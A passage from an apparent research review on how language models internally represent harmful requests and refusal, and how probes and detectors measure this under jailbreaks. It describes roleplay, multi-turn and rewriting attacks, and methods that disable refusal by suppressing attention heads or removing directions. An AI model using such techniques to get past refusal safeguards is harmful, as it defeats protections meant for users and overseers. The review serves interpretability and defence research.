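The fourth row supports the view less well. At a threshold of zero, about 45% of the harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted without any jailbreak fell on the harmless side, as did about 41% of those that Llama 3 accepted. The group averages were positive, but the method found no surviving harm signal for many individual requests. Zhao and colleagues had already improved the detector by adding some accepted harmful requests to the examples that define the harmful centre.

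### Harm or subject matter

A surviving signal might reflect the model's judgement that a request is harmful, or only the request's topic, such as bombs or fraud. The XSTest results are evidence against the simplest version of the second possibility, in which the signal responds to harmful-sounding words. Those prompts contain words like "kill" and "strangle", but they fell on the harmless side at the last instruction token even when the model refused them. However, Zhao and colleagues used other XSTest prompts, which the models had accepted, to help define the harmless centre. The refused prompts may have fallen on the harmless side partly because they share a style with those examples.

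Other results suggest that a request's subject matter contributes a lot to the harm direction. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a fine-grained understanding of risk, but the same result would be expected if the hidden states recorded what a request is about.

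Latent Guard also did badly on unfamiliar material. On texts that OpenAI had labelled for content moderation, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of the sexual content, but 94.1% after Zhao and colleagues added 50 sexual examples to the harmful centre. A general judgement of harm shouldn't need examples of each subject. But many of the moderation texts, unlike the training requests, aren't clear instructions, and a crude detector could miss a general judgement that the model does make. The Llama 2 version caught 82.3% of the sexual content without extra examples, but it flagged about 65% of the safe messages in another dataset, ToxicChat.

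Evidence from fine-tuning supports the view better. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to accept other harmful requests, yet the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. Each request was worded identically before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the lost refusal. The scores could still reflect a request's topic rather than a judgement that it is harmful, because both could survive training that mainly changes how the model replies.

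However, at the last template token, harmful requests that the fine-tuned model accepted still differed from harmless ones along a direction that could cause refusal. That position therefore reflects more than what the model is about to do.

### Roleplay with the topic held constant

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, controlled for topic more directly. They took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, a similar collection, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each that kept the topic, grammatical form and requested output but removed the harmful goal. They placed both versions inside the same four persona framings and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. With these framings, refusal rates for the harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and collection, to 0–10.4%.

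Let $r$ be the average difference between the hidden states of harmful requests and their harmless counterparts when they appear alone, and let $\delta$ be the same difference inside a persona framing. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the original difference survived as

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. They calculated $\rho$ once over the tokens of the request and once over the template tokens that introduce the reply.

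The framing led Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 to answer some AdvBench requests they had refused. In the models' later layers, these requests kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference when measured at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between recognising harm and refusing the "safety relay", and they argue that roleplay weakens it.

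The result looks less dramatic when compared with failed jailbreaks. Even when a model kept refusing inside the framing, only 0.26 to 0.30 of the difference remained at the start of the reply, so most of the drop seems to come from the framing itself. Some of these groups are also very small. For two of the framings, Llama 3.1 kept refusing only four or five AdvBench requests.

In the Llama and Qwen models, the two conditions also differed in more than roleplay, because plain requests came with a short system prompt and the roleplay versions didn't. Gemma 2 had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

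Chowdhury and colleagues then changed the hidden states at the start of the reply. Putting the missing difference back restored refusal in up to 100% of cases at the best settings. Removing the difference from plain harmful requests stopped refusal in up to 96.8% of cases. They computed and tested these changes on the same requests, so they treat the results as exploratory.

A later experiment used separate requests for testing and shifted the models' hidden states towards those produced without the fictional scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also increased refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama 3.1 and 87.4 points in Gemma 2. The shift therefore made the models more inclined to refuse without restoring the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. That fits the idea that hidden states at the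 start of the reply mostly concern refusal.

The matched counterparts make it much less likely that the signal at the request reflects only topic. Nobody independently checked the counterparts, but excluding two that Chowdhury and colleagues knew to be defective barely changed the results of their later interventions. The signal could still be less than a judgement of harm, because the framing leaves the wording of the harmful request unchanged and $\rho$ averages over exactly those words. A request to steal a password and one to protect it would still differ there even if the model ended up treating both as parts of a legitimate exercise.

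The order of the text makes this problem worse. Each framing follows the request with a task and rules for the answer. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this later text can't affect the request's hidden states, so it can't remove the harm signal measured there. Yet adding it to the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 53.7 percentage points. The model could have registered harm at the request and revised that assessment a few tokens later, and these measurements can't distinguish that from a failure to act on an unchanged assessment. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this problem when a template puts the request last, because the token they measure can then draw on the whole framing.

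### Attention heads that stay active

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B that keep registering harm during a jailbreak. They started with about 10,000 jailbreak prompts and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version. That left 176 pairs of requests for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

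They took a refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it back through the earlier layers to calculate how strongly each head contributes to it. For each head, they then compared the distributions of this contribution for harmless, harmful and jailbroken prompts. They measured the overlap between two distributions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, as

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\left(p_1(x), p_2(x)\right)\,dx$$

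which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Yin and colleagues selected heads that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts (an overlap below 0.5), then checked how jailbreaks changed them. Of the 416 heads they examined in Llama 3, 80 responded to jailbroken prompts much as they did to plain harmful ones, 21 contributed less to refusal and 17 contributed more. The numbers for Llama 2 were 43, 20 and 19, out of 480. The weakened heads were mostly in the first few layers, and the strengthened ones were mostly in the middle.

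Suppressing eight of the weakened heads made the models answer most plain harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Refusal can therefore fail when only a small part of the network changes, so other signals could survive. Yin and colleagues don't claim that every real jailbreak works this way.

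They call the surviving activity "robust harmful features", but they measured it along a refusal direction. In the two-axis example, they showed that some contributions to the refusal coordinate fell while others held steady or rose. This doesn't show that a harm coordinate held steady while the refusal coordinate fell.

A more serious doubt comes from Yin and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens, which separated the effect of the original request from that of the text the jailbreak added. The request's words had similar, small effects on the weakened and strengthened heads. The added text lowered the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads by about the same amount. So the strengthened heads were responding mainly to the jailbreak text, which might be unusual, forceful or full of suspicious vocabulary. Putting the same text around harmless requests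 would show whether these heads respond to harm at all. The 80 heads in Llama 3 that hardly changed are more plausible carriers of a harm signal, although Yin and colleagues selected them by comparing harmful requests with Alpaca instructions, which also differ in topic.

The strengthened heads don't account for most of the surviving activity either. Suppressing them during jailbreaks reduced average activity in later layers by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. That average ignores sign, so it counts activity that opposes refusal the same as activity that promotes it.

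Yin and colleagues built a useful detector from a broader set of heads. They tested it on ten datasets, averaging its F1 score over the harmful and harmless classes. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With Llama 3 8B, the detector scored 0.888 overall, against 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a trained safety classifier. With Gemma 2B, it raised the score on a set of adversarial prompts from 0.270 to 0.976.

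These models' hidden states contain information about jailbroken requests that isn't reflected in their refusals. But a detector that only recognised jailbreak text would also do well on such a dataset if the harmless half contained little of it. On ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations, the version for Gemma 27B scored 0.437, hardly better than the model's refusals at 0.423.

### Attacks spread over several messages

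An attacker can also pursue a harmful goal over several messages that each look fairly innocent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studies three automated attacks of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One escalates gradually, another approaches the subject through linked fictional characters, and the third plans a strategy before the conversation starts. Each conversation had at most ten turns.

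They computed harm directions from 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench and 100 harmless goals on matching topics, using the last token of the user's message. When they tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another dataset, the directions separated the two groups better (measured by AUROC) as the conversations progressed. Separation was generally best when the model had the whole conversation and worse when it had only the latest message, so the signal depends on more than the words of that message.

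Husieva and Alvarez also computed an outcome direction by contrasting successful and failed attacks at the token that ends the user's turn, and used it as a rough substitute for a refusal direction. It separated successful from failed attacks less well than the harm directions separated their own two groups, and it was only weakly aligned with the harm directions. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by preventing the model from registering harm.

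That comparison is uneven because telling an attack from a harmless conversation should be easier than telling a successful attack from a failed one, when both attacks pursue a harmful goal. The harm direction could separate its two classes better for that reason alone. The outcome label is also based on the conversation's final answer, so it doesn't directly measure refusal.

Topic is a bigger problem here than in the roleplay study because the test goals, unlike the training goals, did not come in matched pairs. The harmful test goals include smuggling ivory and falsifying financial records, while the harmless ones include why Napoleon invaded Russia and how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag. Separability would rise as the attacks came closer to their real subject, even if the model did not represent that subject as harmful. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may express the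 harmful intention more explicitly.

The harm directions also worked best on the type of attack that produced them, and directions from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity. If the models made a single judgement of harm, a direction found with one type of attack should work better on the others. These directions probably include some of each attack's style, or else harm has no single direction in these models.

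An earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), which Husieva and Alvarez describe as the closest to theirs, measured Llama 3 8B's hidden states during its replies in five gradually escalating conversations. It found movement in the opposite direction, with the states shifting towards those associated with harmless material as the conversations went on. The two results can both be true, because a model could register harm in a user's message and lose that signal while replying. If these five conversations are representative, gradual escalation differs from single-message persona framing, where Chua and colleagues saw the harm signal return during the reply.

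## The view that the boundary follows wording rather than harm

Topic and phrasing could explain many of the harm signals in the previous section. A third view is that they explain most of what probes detect. On this view, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca separates the two datasets' prompts almost perfectly because it has learned how AdvBench prompts are written.

That would explain why harmful requests rewritten as stories or code end up on the harmless side. The probe detects the style of the harmful training examples, and the rewritten requests no longer have it. Its failure to flag them would not show that the model misclassified them or that the model's harm signal had lost its link to refusal, because the probe never measured harm.

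This view is about the boundaries that researchers fit. It's easy to confuse with the stronger claim that hidden states contain no information about harm beyond wording. The evidence for that stronger claim is much weaker.

### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both the harmful and the harmless examples, trained on the last token's hidden state at the final layer. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested each probe on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, a second set of everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly for three of the models.

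| Model | Harmful training set | New prompts from the training datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
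| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The probes missed most of the unfamiliar harmful requests, and using larger models did not help. These requests came from a different list but were not disguised, so a probe that detected a stable representation of harm should have caught most of them.

### What vocabulary and sentence form explain

Wang and colleagues then compared the probes with Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that sees only the text. It counts single words or sequences of two or three words and adds up how strongly each one suggests a harmful request:

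$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_i n_i(x)\,\log\frac{P(i \mid \text{harmful})}{P(i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $n_i(x)$ is the number of times word or sequence $i$ occurs in the prompt. On new prompts from the training datasets, this classifier was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%. So near-perfect accuracy on such a test is no evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm. The comparison doesn't show that the probe relies on the same words, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons. But probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate in the three models that Wang and colleagues checked.

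In the next control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten versions, so neither dangerous content nor dangerous vocabulary is necessary for a flag.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench requests, changing their form but keeping their innocent meaning. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, which rules out that the earlier flags were caused by the innocent topics or simply by GPT-4o having edited the requests.

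Wang and colleagues didn't paraphrase the original harmful requests in the same way. If the probes had still flagged the paraphrases, that would have been evidence that harm mattered as well as form. The cleaned requests may also be stranger than the bread example suggests, because the researchers told GPT-4o to use similar-sounding substitutes and suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

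Vocabulary also affects the probes. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which use words like "kill" in harmless senses. Vocabulary can affect models' own refusals too. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined models trained to resist instructions planted in the material they process, and found that adding a single word common in attacks increased false refusals by up to 50%.

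Other types of classifier did no better than the support vector machine on the cleaned requests in Gemma 3 4B, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the failure. Chat training doesn't explain it either, because probes on base models failed on unfamiliar data about as badly as probes on chat models. The most likely cause is the training data. Nearly every request with the form of an AdvBench prompt was harmful, so the probe could fit the data well without separating form from harm.

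Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. Their evidence is that three of the models, when asked directly whether prompts were safe, answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They may be right, but the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. If word counts can sort datasets like these, a model could also sort them without understanding much about harm.

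### A misplaced threshold or a wrong direction

One way a probe can fail on a new dataset is that its scores shift while it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. For example, harmful training prompts might score around 2 and harmless ones around −2, with the threshold at 0. In a new dataset written in a different style, harmful prompts might score around −1 and harmless ones around −5. The probe would miss every harmful prompt, but its AUROC would be 1 because every harmful prompt would still score higher than every harmless one. Moving the threshold to −3 would fix the problem.

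This can happen whenever a change in style shifts every hidden state by the same vector, as steering does. But if harmful and harmless prompts in the new dataset both scored around −3, no threshold would separate them. The probe's direction would be wrong for that dataset, and only this kind of failure is evidence that the probe didn't capture harm.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold but no AUROC, so their results only partly separate the two failures. When ForbiddenQuestions supplied the harmful examples, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench requests. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests. A probe that ranked harmful requests above harmless ones couldn't produce this result at any threshold, so the direction was wrong, at least among the highest-scoring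 prompts. When BeaverTailsEval supplied the harmful examples, the probes for four of the seven models flagged a larger share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

More varied training data gives a much better direction. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and benign prompts. They tested probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on each harmful dataset after leaving that dataset out of training. The AUROC for separating the unseen harmful prompts from a shared pool of benign ones was at least 0.98 for AdvBench and between 0.81 and 0.89 for HarmBench, the two collections on which Wang and colleagues' probes did so badly.

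The Gemma 4 probe, however, caught only 21% of AdvBench requests when its threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts, despite an AUROC of 0.98. The ranking doesn't show that the probes detect harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that it does. Much of the benign pool is ordinary chat, so the probes could produce the same result by detecting a style common to many harmful datasets.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much better probes perform when their training data includes prompts from the dataset they are tested on. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same 18 datasets, but 0.912 when the tested dataset was absent from training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from features of its hidden state. Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only benign prompts, so identifying the dataset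 would often reveal the label.

Dataset style is therefore an obvious possible cause of the gap, but it remains unproven. Standard techniques for reducing dependence on dataset style did not close the gap, and David and Fomin report that the dataset-specific features Fomin identified did not account for it.

### Prompts built to defeat keyword matching

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on data in which the wording reveals whether a prompt is safe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos instead trained probes on XSTest, where words like "kill" occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. For each test, Tsatsos left one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts out of the training data, so the probe couldn't learn from other examples of the same contrast.

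Tsatsos mainly wanted to find out whether a probe still works after further training changes the model. He trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled reasoning model. The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° from base model to successor, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

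A rotation of this size reduces a probe's separation of the two groups only modestly. If the groups formed round clouds of equal size and the rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 87% for a rotation of 30°. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the formula predicts for their rotations. A probe's score depends only on the part of a hidden state that lies along the probe's weights, so some of the rotation may be in directions that don't affect the score. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts, including one for whether a prompt begins with "How".

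Successful transfer doesn't count against the wording view, because a signal of wording could survive further training as well as a signal of harm could. Comparing the probes with keyword classifiers is more informative. On XSTest, the base-model probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.728. The probes did better on all eight groups of held-out prompts in all four model families, so keywords can't fully explain their success.

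This doesn't quite show that the probes detected harm. The text classifier was trained only on a few hundred prompts, and nothing in them would indicate that Python is a programming language. A hidden state can contain that information, so a probe could outperform the classifier by using differences in meaning other than harm, such as whether the thing being killed is a person or a piece of software.

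Still, these probes separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts well, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe ones. Hidden states seem to contain information that distinguishes the two, and a probe is more likely to use it if its training data makes keywords unreliable signs of harm. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard also did well on safe XSTest prompts after they included some of them among its harmless examples.

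Much of the probes' advantage over the text classifier disappeared on OR-Bench, an independent set of 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes' AUROC was between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the margin was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones.

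When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, the same probes had an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. Their AUROC depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used for comparison, as one would expect if the probes partly responded to how harmful a prompt sounds.

These results show both kinds of failure. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts. A new threshold could correct much of that, but not the lower AUROC, which means the probes ranked many benign prompts above toxic ones. Some of those apparent mistakes could be disputed labels, since OR-Bench's own moderation process determined which prompts counted as benign.

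### One direction or many

"Harmful" covers requests as different as racial abuse, tax fraud and weapons. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 such subcategories. Each probe was trained on the attention units' outputs at every token of 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca prompts. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data.

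To find out how many directions the 55 probes really used, Shah and colleagues placed their weight vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ in descending order. These measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest $K$ for which the first $K$ directions account for at least a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

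$$\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,(\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_{55}^2)$$

With $\tau$ at 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer but one. The 55 probes therefore pointed in almost the same direction, which suggests a single representation of harm.

But every probe also had to distinguish its subcategory from Alpaca, so the shared direction could just as well represent being unlike an Alpaca prompt. Training probes for 55 harmless subjects against the same Alpaca prompts would help settle this. If those probes also shared one direction, the low rank would be weak evidence that the direction represents harm. Two other results suggest that the probes learned more than harm. The highest-scoring words for the weapons probe included "terrorism", but also "Halifax" and "the". When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups had almost no relation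 to the broader categories of harm.

Directions other than the shared one also worked. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained new probes on what remained. Average accuracy fell only to about 87%. Each probe used 20 prompts, so some of that success may reflect chance differences between the two small samples. On HarmBench and a set of school mathematics problems, the original probes combined averaged 65% accuracy.

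Harm looks less unified in other measurements. Zhao and colleagues' directions for different categories of harm overlapped only partly. David and Fomin found much less overlap in Gemma 4. They computed a direction for each source of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks and planted instructions, and the average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.18.

A simple model shows what a single boundary does with such directions. Suppose that each source's direction has length one and consists of a shared part $c$ and a part $u_k$ of its own:

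$$v_k = c + u_k$$

If the separate parts are at right angles to $c$ and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two sources equals $\lVert c \rVert^2$. With a value of 0.18, a boundary based on one source captures only 18% of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts from another. Averaging eight sources partly cancels the separate parts and raises the figure to

$$\frac{0.18}{\sqrt{0.18 + 0.82/8}} \approx 0.34$$

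This would help explain why probes trained on several datasets do better on unfamiliar ones. David and Fomin's averaged directions did separate harmful prompts from an unseen source, with an AUROC of 0.74 in Gemma 4, 0.93 in Llama 3.1 and 0.96 in Qwen3.5. A boundary fitted to many kinds of harm therefore moves towards what its training sources share, and it most strongly reflects the kinds with the most examples. The shared feature might be harm or a way of asking for forbidden things.

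### Control tasks

Researchers who study how language models represent grammar faced a similar problem several years earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe had found grammatical information in the hidden states or had learned the task on its own. For example, a probe might memorise that "walk" is a verb without detecting the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

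For a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels every occurrence accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe on the false labels. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising, because the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its probing method reached 74% accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other tests had suggested that the method learned very little. Hidden states can identify the word, so they already contain some of the information needed for the control task.

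For harmful requests, the main problem is that a probe may only match keywords, and the original method would not detect this. If every request occurs once and gets a random label, no probe can predict the labels of new requests, so control accuracy stays near 50%. Even a keyword-matching probe would then look highly selective.

A useful control has to assign the random labels according to the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this in a different setting, where a probe could infer the answer from a hidden state's position in the model's reasoning. One control assigns the same random label to every state at a given position, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

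Both controls would be easy to adapt. The first would give every request with a given sentence pattern the same random label, which a probe could predict only by recognising the pattern. The second would shuffle the harmful and harmless labels among requests that share a pattern. A probe that detects harm should clearly outperform probes trained on either set of control labels.

### A minimal-pair test

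Pairs of nearly identical prompts allow a more direct test. The example below includes two comparisons, one that changes the harm with almost no change in wording and another that changes only the wording.

| Form | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Question | I want my neighbour to feel too frightened to stay. What should I put in a note to her? | I'm sorry my neighbour feels too frightened to stay. What should I put in a note to her? |
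| Command | Write my neighbour a note that makes her too frightened to stay. | Write my neighbour a note for when she's too frightened to stay. |

All four prompts contain "frightened", and the two questions end with the same sentence. Let $s$ be the probe's score, with $+$ and $-$ for harmful and harmless and $Q$ and $C$ for question and command. The average effect of harm is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{+Q} - s_{-Q}) + (s_{+C} - s_{-C})\right]$$

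and the average effect of form is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{+Q} - s_{+C}) + (s_{-Q} - s_{-C})\right]$$

If the boundary tracks harm, $H$ should be clearly positive over many such sets and $W$ close to zero. If it tracks form, $W$ should be far from zero and $H$ small. Both formulas subtract one score from another, so the probe's offset cancels and a misplaced threshold can't affect the result. Wang and colleagues' experiment covered three of the four cells, omitting only the harmful request in a new form.

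A convincing version would need hundreds of sets on varied subjects, with some sentence patterns reserved for testing. The experimenters should run a text-only classifier on the same pairs, to check whether small phrases such as "I want" are enough to identify the harmful prompts. People who don't know the purpose of the test should judge which prompts are harmful. The experimenters should also record which prompts the model refuses and calculate $H$ separately for the sets in which it answers all four. A positive $H$ there couldn't come from a difference between refusing and answering.

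## How prompts, layers and token positions change the answer

Even a well-matched set of prompts tests a boundary only at the layer and token where researchers read the hidden state. Jailbreak studies differ in which layer and token they read, which jailbreaks they test and which prompts they use for comparison, and this explains some of the disagreement between the three views. The same model can give opposite results depending on whether the jailbreak uses persona framing or rewriting, or whether researchers read the hidden state at the end of the request or partway through the reply.

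### Larger samples and a closed region

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, attributed much of the disagreement to small samples. They repeated three earlier two-dimensional plots of hidden states, using both small and larger samples. In the plot that followed He and colleagues' setup, with 100 prompts of each type, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups and most jailbreaks lay among the harmless ones. With 5,000 harmful and harmless prompts, no straight line separated the groups, and about half the jailbreaks lay among the harmful ones. In another plot, jailbreaks were close to the harmless prompts with 60 prompts of each type, but away from both groups with 500. In the last plot, jailbreaks lay between the two groups with 60 prompts of each type, but on the harmful side with 500.

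Small samples can mislead, but the larger samples also gave conflicting results, perhaps partly because the plots used different methods to reduce the hidden states to fewer dimensions. The larger samples were also more varied, because AdvBench has only 520 requests and most of the thousands of harmful prompts had to come from other collections.

For their main analysis, Gao and colleagues ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna 7B: 20,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from seven methods, with nearly half from one method. The researchers recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer and used multidimensional scaling to plot these states on a plane, keeping the distances between them as close as possible to the original distances.

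In these plots the harmful prompts formed a cluster, and most of the jailbreaks lay outside it in separate areas. The separation began in the lowest layers and was greatest in the low and middle ones. Gao and colleagues concluded that a closed "safety boundary" surrounds the harmful prompts, and that a jailbreak works by leaving this region in any direction, without having to join the harmless prompts. In the middle layers, however, the jailbreaks did come closer to the harmless prompts.

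On this account, a jailbreak can succeed by making a request look unfamiliar, even if the request doesn't look harmless. That would fit Lin and colleagues' puzzling finding that successful jailbreaks of Vicuna 7B, a model from the same family, moved away from the harmless prompts.

### Why overlap in a plot proves little

Gao and colleagues also concluded that no flat boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers, because the two groups overlap in the plots. This doesn't follow. Suppose that the groups differ along one direction, where harmful prompts average 2, harmless ones average −2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at zero would sort about 98% of them correctly. With groups of equal size, the total variance along that direction is only

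$$1 + 2^2 = 5$$

If the prompts also vary along two other directions, perhaps length and subject, with a variance of 100 each, a two-dimensional plot will mostly show those two directions. The groups will overlap almost completely, even though a probe could separate them. Wang and colleagues' probes separated similar datasets in other chat models, though they may have relied on the prompts' wording.

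A measurement in the full space is more informative. Gao and colleagues calculated a ball that contained 80% of the harmful prompts and found that fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks fell inside it, so the jailbreaks had moved. But the ball is a region of recognised harm only if it excludes most harmless prompts, and they didn't calculate how many of those it contained.

### Random shifts

To show that the closed region affects behaviour, Gao and colleagues pushed the hidden states of harmful requests in random directions. If $h$ is a hidden state and $\hat u$ a random direction of length one, the shifted state is

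$$h' = h + r\hat u$$

With no shift, Vicuna 7B refused more than 99% of the requests. As the distance $r$ grew, refusals fell slowly, then sharply, then slowly again. In the first layer, the sharp fall came between $r = 10$ and $r = 20$. Gao and colleagues used the distance at which refusals fell fastest, which they call the "most vulnerable distance", to estimate how far away the boundary is. This distance was larger in deeper layers, so they concluded that the low and middle layers have the smallest safe regions.

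However, a large random shift might simply damage the model. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so garbled text counted as a successful attack. Their four sample replies are inconclusive. At a distance of 30 the model complied fluently, at 80 it produced a broken fragment of a refusal, and at 100 it answered in the form of a slide presentation. In Ball and colleagues' control experiment, by contrast, a random vector made several models refuse many jailbreaks they had previously answered.

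The geometry makes the result harder to interpret. Vicuna 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction of length one typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ along any given direction. A shift of 20 moves a request by only about 0.3 along a harm or refusal direction, and is as likely to move it away from a flat boundary as towards it. If refusal depended only on which side of a flat boundary a request was on, random shifts could never stop more than half of the refusals. A bigger fall in refusals would be evidence that refused requests lie in a closed region, but we would also expect one if the shift had broken the model.

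The increase with depth may also have a simpler explanation. Every layer adds to the hidden state, and the vectors usually get longer in deeper layers. A shift of 20 is then a smaller relative change in a deep layer than in an early one. Dividing each distance by the typical length of a hidden state at that layer would show whether the region grows relative to the hidden states.

### A defence that confines hidden states

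Gao and colleagues built a defence on the same idea. In a few layers, it replaces a number $x$ in the hidden state with

$$x' = \alpha\tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big)+\mu$$

where $\mu$ is that layer's average value, which they calculated from 400 AdvBench requests. The tanh function levels off, so no value can end up more than $\alpha$ away from the average. Near the average, the formula multiplies the deviation by about $\alpha\beta$, so it leaves ordinary values alone only if $\alpha\beta$ is close to 1. An automatic search chose the layers and settings that produced many refusals while changing few layers.

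Gao and colleagues report that the defence stopped over 98% of attacks on average and reduced general ability by less than 2%. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model refused in a test with 50 harmful requests.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, undefended | Vicuna 7B, defended | Llama 2 7B, undefended | Llama 2 7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended text | 4 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Automatically varied persona prompts | 6 | 44 | 98 | 100 |
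| Rewriting by another model | 30 | 76 | 72 | 92 |
| Nested fiction | 10 | 58 | 74 | 100 |

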